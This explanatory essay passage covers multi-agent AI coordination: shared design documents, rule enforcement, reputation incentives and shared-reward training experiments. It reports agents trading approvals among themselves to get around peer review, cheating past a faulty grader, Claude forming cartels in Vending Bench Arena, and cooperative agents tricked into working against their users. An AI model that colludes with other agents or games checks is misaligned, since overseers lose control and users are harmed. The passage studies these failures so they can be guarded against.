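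In the new version, agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision links to the document, and the compiler checks the link. A neutral agent resolves conflicts between changes. Agents also maintain a short guide to surprising things they have learned, which every agent receives when it starts.

Cursor tested both versions by having them rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or to Cursor's tests. Every configuration of the new system passed all the tests, while the old one got stuck in conflicts between its agents' changes.

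The result is impressive, but Cursor changed many things at once, so we can't tell how much the shared documents or the neutral agent contributed. The task also came with an unusually complete manual. A shared document would help two agents redrafting the supply contract only if one of them noticed that "fees" could mean two things and wrote down which one it had chosen.

### Rules that agents can't bargain over

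Whether a rule works depends partly on who enforces it. The ban on cheating in DeepMind's competition failed because only a faulty grader enforced it. Hugging Face's nine-day PyBot experiment in November 2026 also suggests that enforcement matters, because limits enforced from outside the group held, while the agents traded approvals among themselves.

A spending cap built into the payment software works whatever the agents want, but a rule that a second agent must approve each payment works only if that agent is willing to refuse. If it will soon need approval for its own payments, refusing may hurt its chances of getting it. A company could reduce the temptation to approve by choosing each reviewer at random from agents that have no requests of their own waiting.

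Governments deal with a similar problem by separating powers, so that different bodies make the rules, carry them out and judge disputes. Drexler's agency applies the same idea to AI by separating planning, choosing, acting and oversight. The agents in each role also need different permissions and no reason to do one another favours, because agents with separate titles can still trade approvals.

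Outside limits have a weakness too, because a designer can enforce only what software can recognise. Software can block an email to an unknown address or a payment above $500, but it can't easily block an email that misleads a supplier without containing a false sentence. For such cases, people still need agents with good judgement or have to review the work themselves.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a broader set of institutions for networks of agents that might together become generally capable. The agents would trade with one another in markets wholly or partly sealed off from the rest of the economy. Auditable records, reputations and human oversight would help people find and discourage bad behaviour. The proposal has not been tested, and its parts face different difficulties.

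Reputation, for example, deters an agent only if it expects to need its good name later. Suppose an honest agent earns v from each job, and δ is the chance that another job follows. Cheating once brings an extra gain g, but nobody hires the agent again. Honesty then pays if

g ≤ δv / (1 − δ)

If v is $10 and δ is 0.9, the agent's future work is worth $90, so it gains nothing by cheating for $50. If δ is 0.1, that work is worth only $1.11. An agent created for one task is close to the second case. Even a long-lived agent loses little by cheating if its owner can start an identical copy under a new name. A reputation therefore has to belong to someone who can't be replaced so easily, such as the owner, who could also pay a deposit in advance.

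Anthropic also argues that rules borrowed from human organisations may be wasteful for agents or easy for them to escape. Human organisations hold long meetings before they act, and their members become more specialised over time. But explaining a situation to another agent takes an agent about as much effort as doing the work, and people can copy an agent or give it a new job at any moment.

### Who deserves the credit

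Developers can also train agents to coordinate, instead of designing an organisation for them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. With a group, the developer has to decide which agent's behaviour led to the result. For example, one agent may only write the final answer, using a vital fact that another supplied.

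Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, gave all the members of a team the same reward. Their teams were four copies of one small model, with no roles and no leader. Each agent could decide when to work alone, send a message or read its messages. If N agents may each write up to L tokens, and together they write T, the team's reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × T/(NL))

S is 1 if at least one member gives the right answer, and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its allowance gets 0.875, but one that fails gets 0 however little it wrote, so it can't gain by giving up early.

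Eight teams attempt each problem separately. The training method then calculates how much better or worse each team did than the others:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

Suppose four teams succeed using half their allowance and four fail. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.4375, so A = 1 for the successful teams and A = −1 for the rest. Everything that any member of a successful team wrote then becomes more likely, and everything that any member of a failed team wrote becomes less likely.

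Giving every agent in a successful team the same credit is unfair to individuals, because one that sent useless messages is rewarded as much as the one that found the answer. But the unfairness tends to cancel out over many problems. Useless messages that make no difference appear about as often in successful teams as in failed ones, while those that get in the way appear more often in failed teams, so training discourages them. Each member of a larger team has less effect on the result, so training will probably need more attempts to separate helpful habits from harmless ones.

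Another approach is to give each agent its own share of the credit. The Decoder's *Multi-agent training aims to improve coordination on complex tasks* describes a method from Imperial College London and Ant Group for training a lead agent together with its subagents. The lead agent's reward depends on the final answer, while a subagent's depends partly on how well it did its own task and partly on how much it contributed to the final answer. This gives more precise feedback, but the developer must define a good contribution in advance. If the definition is wrong, subagents may learn to do well on their own tasks without helping the team.

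### What shared rewards taught

In their first test, Jha and colleagues gave each agent in a team one private number between 1 and 99. The team succeeded if any member submitted a complete list of all their numbers in order. The researchers compared the shared reward with two other training methods, using the same number of attempts for each.

| Training | Success rate with four agents |
|---|---|
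| One reward for the whole team | 93% |
| Imitating successful teams | 35% |
| A separate reward for each agent's own list | 13% |

With separate rewards, an agent gained nothing by sending its number, since that only helped others complete their lists. Agents learned to wait for the others' numbers before sharing their own, and many ended up never sharing. Every agent would have done better if all had shared, so the developers' choice of reward created the same kind of trap as in the example of two companies checking a supplier's website. With a shared reward, about 80% of teams learned to have each member send its number once to everyone.

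The 93% figure overstates how useful the teams are, because a team counts as successful even if three members submit wrong lists and one submits the right list. A user who didn't already know the answer would still have to work out which list to believe.

Larger teams found the exchange much harder. If each number reaches a given agent and is recorded correctly with probability q, that agent has the whole list with probability

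q^(N − 1)

When q is 0.9, this is 73% for a team of four but only 21% for a team of 16. Even so, when Jha and colleagues expanded teams trained with four agents to eight, they did better than the alternatives and succeeded more than twenty times as often as teams trained by imitation. With 16 agents, every method did badly.

In the second test, unlike the first, each agent could solve the task alone. The agents searched separate copies of a maze with 27 dead ends, one of which was the exit, and the team succeeded as soon as any agent reached it. Jha and colleagues compared each team with an equal number of single agents that had received the same amount of training.

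A team of six succeeded about seven percentage points more often than six separate agents. A team of four did almost as well as six separate agents. Disabling messages lowered a four-member team's success rate by 19 percentage points. Every agent saw the doors of a room in the same order, so without communication they tended to search the same branch first and did badly when the exit was elsewhere. Agents that could communicate split up the branches and did about equally well wherever the exit was.

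This is some of the best-controlled evidence that communication can help, because the agents working separately had matched training and token allowances. In the maze, agents with separate rewards did about as well as those with a shared reward, so the shared reward wasn't the reason for the benefit there. A report that a branch is empty helps the agent that receives it and takes little effort to send. The advantage over agents working separately disappeared when training didn't begin with demonstrations of how to search. Jha and colleagues used very small models, two simple tasks and one training run for each method, so the results may not carry over to a group writing software.

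Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) gives instructions for a similar experiment that anyone can run for about $50. In its sorting task, the success rate of a group of four agents rose from 6.6% to 82.3% during training. This shows that a group can learn to coordinate, but not that a group is a better choice than a single agent, because no single agent was trained and tested on the same budget.

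### Learning to trust colleagues

OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents. It has gone much further than these experiments but has published much less about its methods. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". He had earlier criticised the field for relying on methods that needed too much guidance from designers. The models' later ability to organise themselves fits his view, although outsiders can't tell how much of that ability came from this training and how much from better models.

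Training agents to cooperate may also teach them to believe and obey one another, as OpenAI suspects it did before the attack on Hugging Face. Jha and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which agents sometimes trusted a teammate's report without checking it.

Their reward formula shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a team normally succeeds using half its token allowance, and checking every message would raise that to 60%. The reward for a success falls from 0.875 to 0.85. Suppose too that one false message ruins the result and a check always catches it. If x is the share of problems with a false message, checking pays only when

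0.85 > 0.875 × (1 − x)

or when x is above about 2.9%. If teammates mislead one another less often than that during training, agents learn that checking is a waste of tokens.

That habit could be dangerous outside training, where other agents may work for somebody else. Suppose the supplier's agent tells the buyer's agent that the cap covers data breaches and that it needn't check the definitions. An agent that has worked only with teammates may accept this as a helpful report. Understanding AI raises the same worry that others might trick cooperative agents on the open internet into working against their users.

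Developers could include unreliable or hostile agents in enough of the training problems to make checking worthwhile. They would have to be careful, because Claude formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena after training that included resisting hostile agents. An agent also has to distinguish between people and other agents, because it should question another agent's order to continue but obey a person's order to stop. Software can help by labelling each message with its sender in a way that other agents can't forge.
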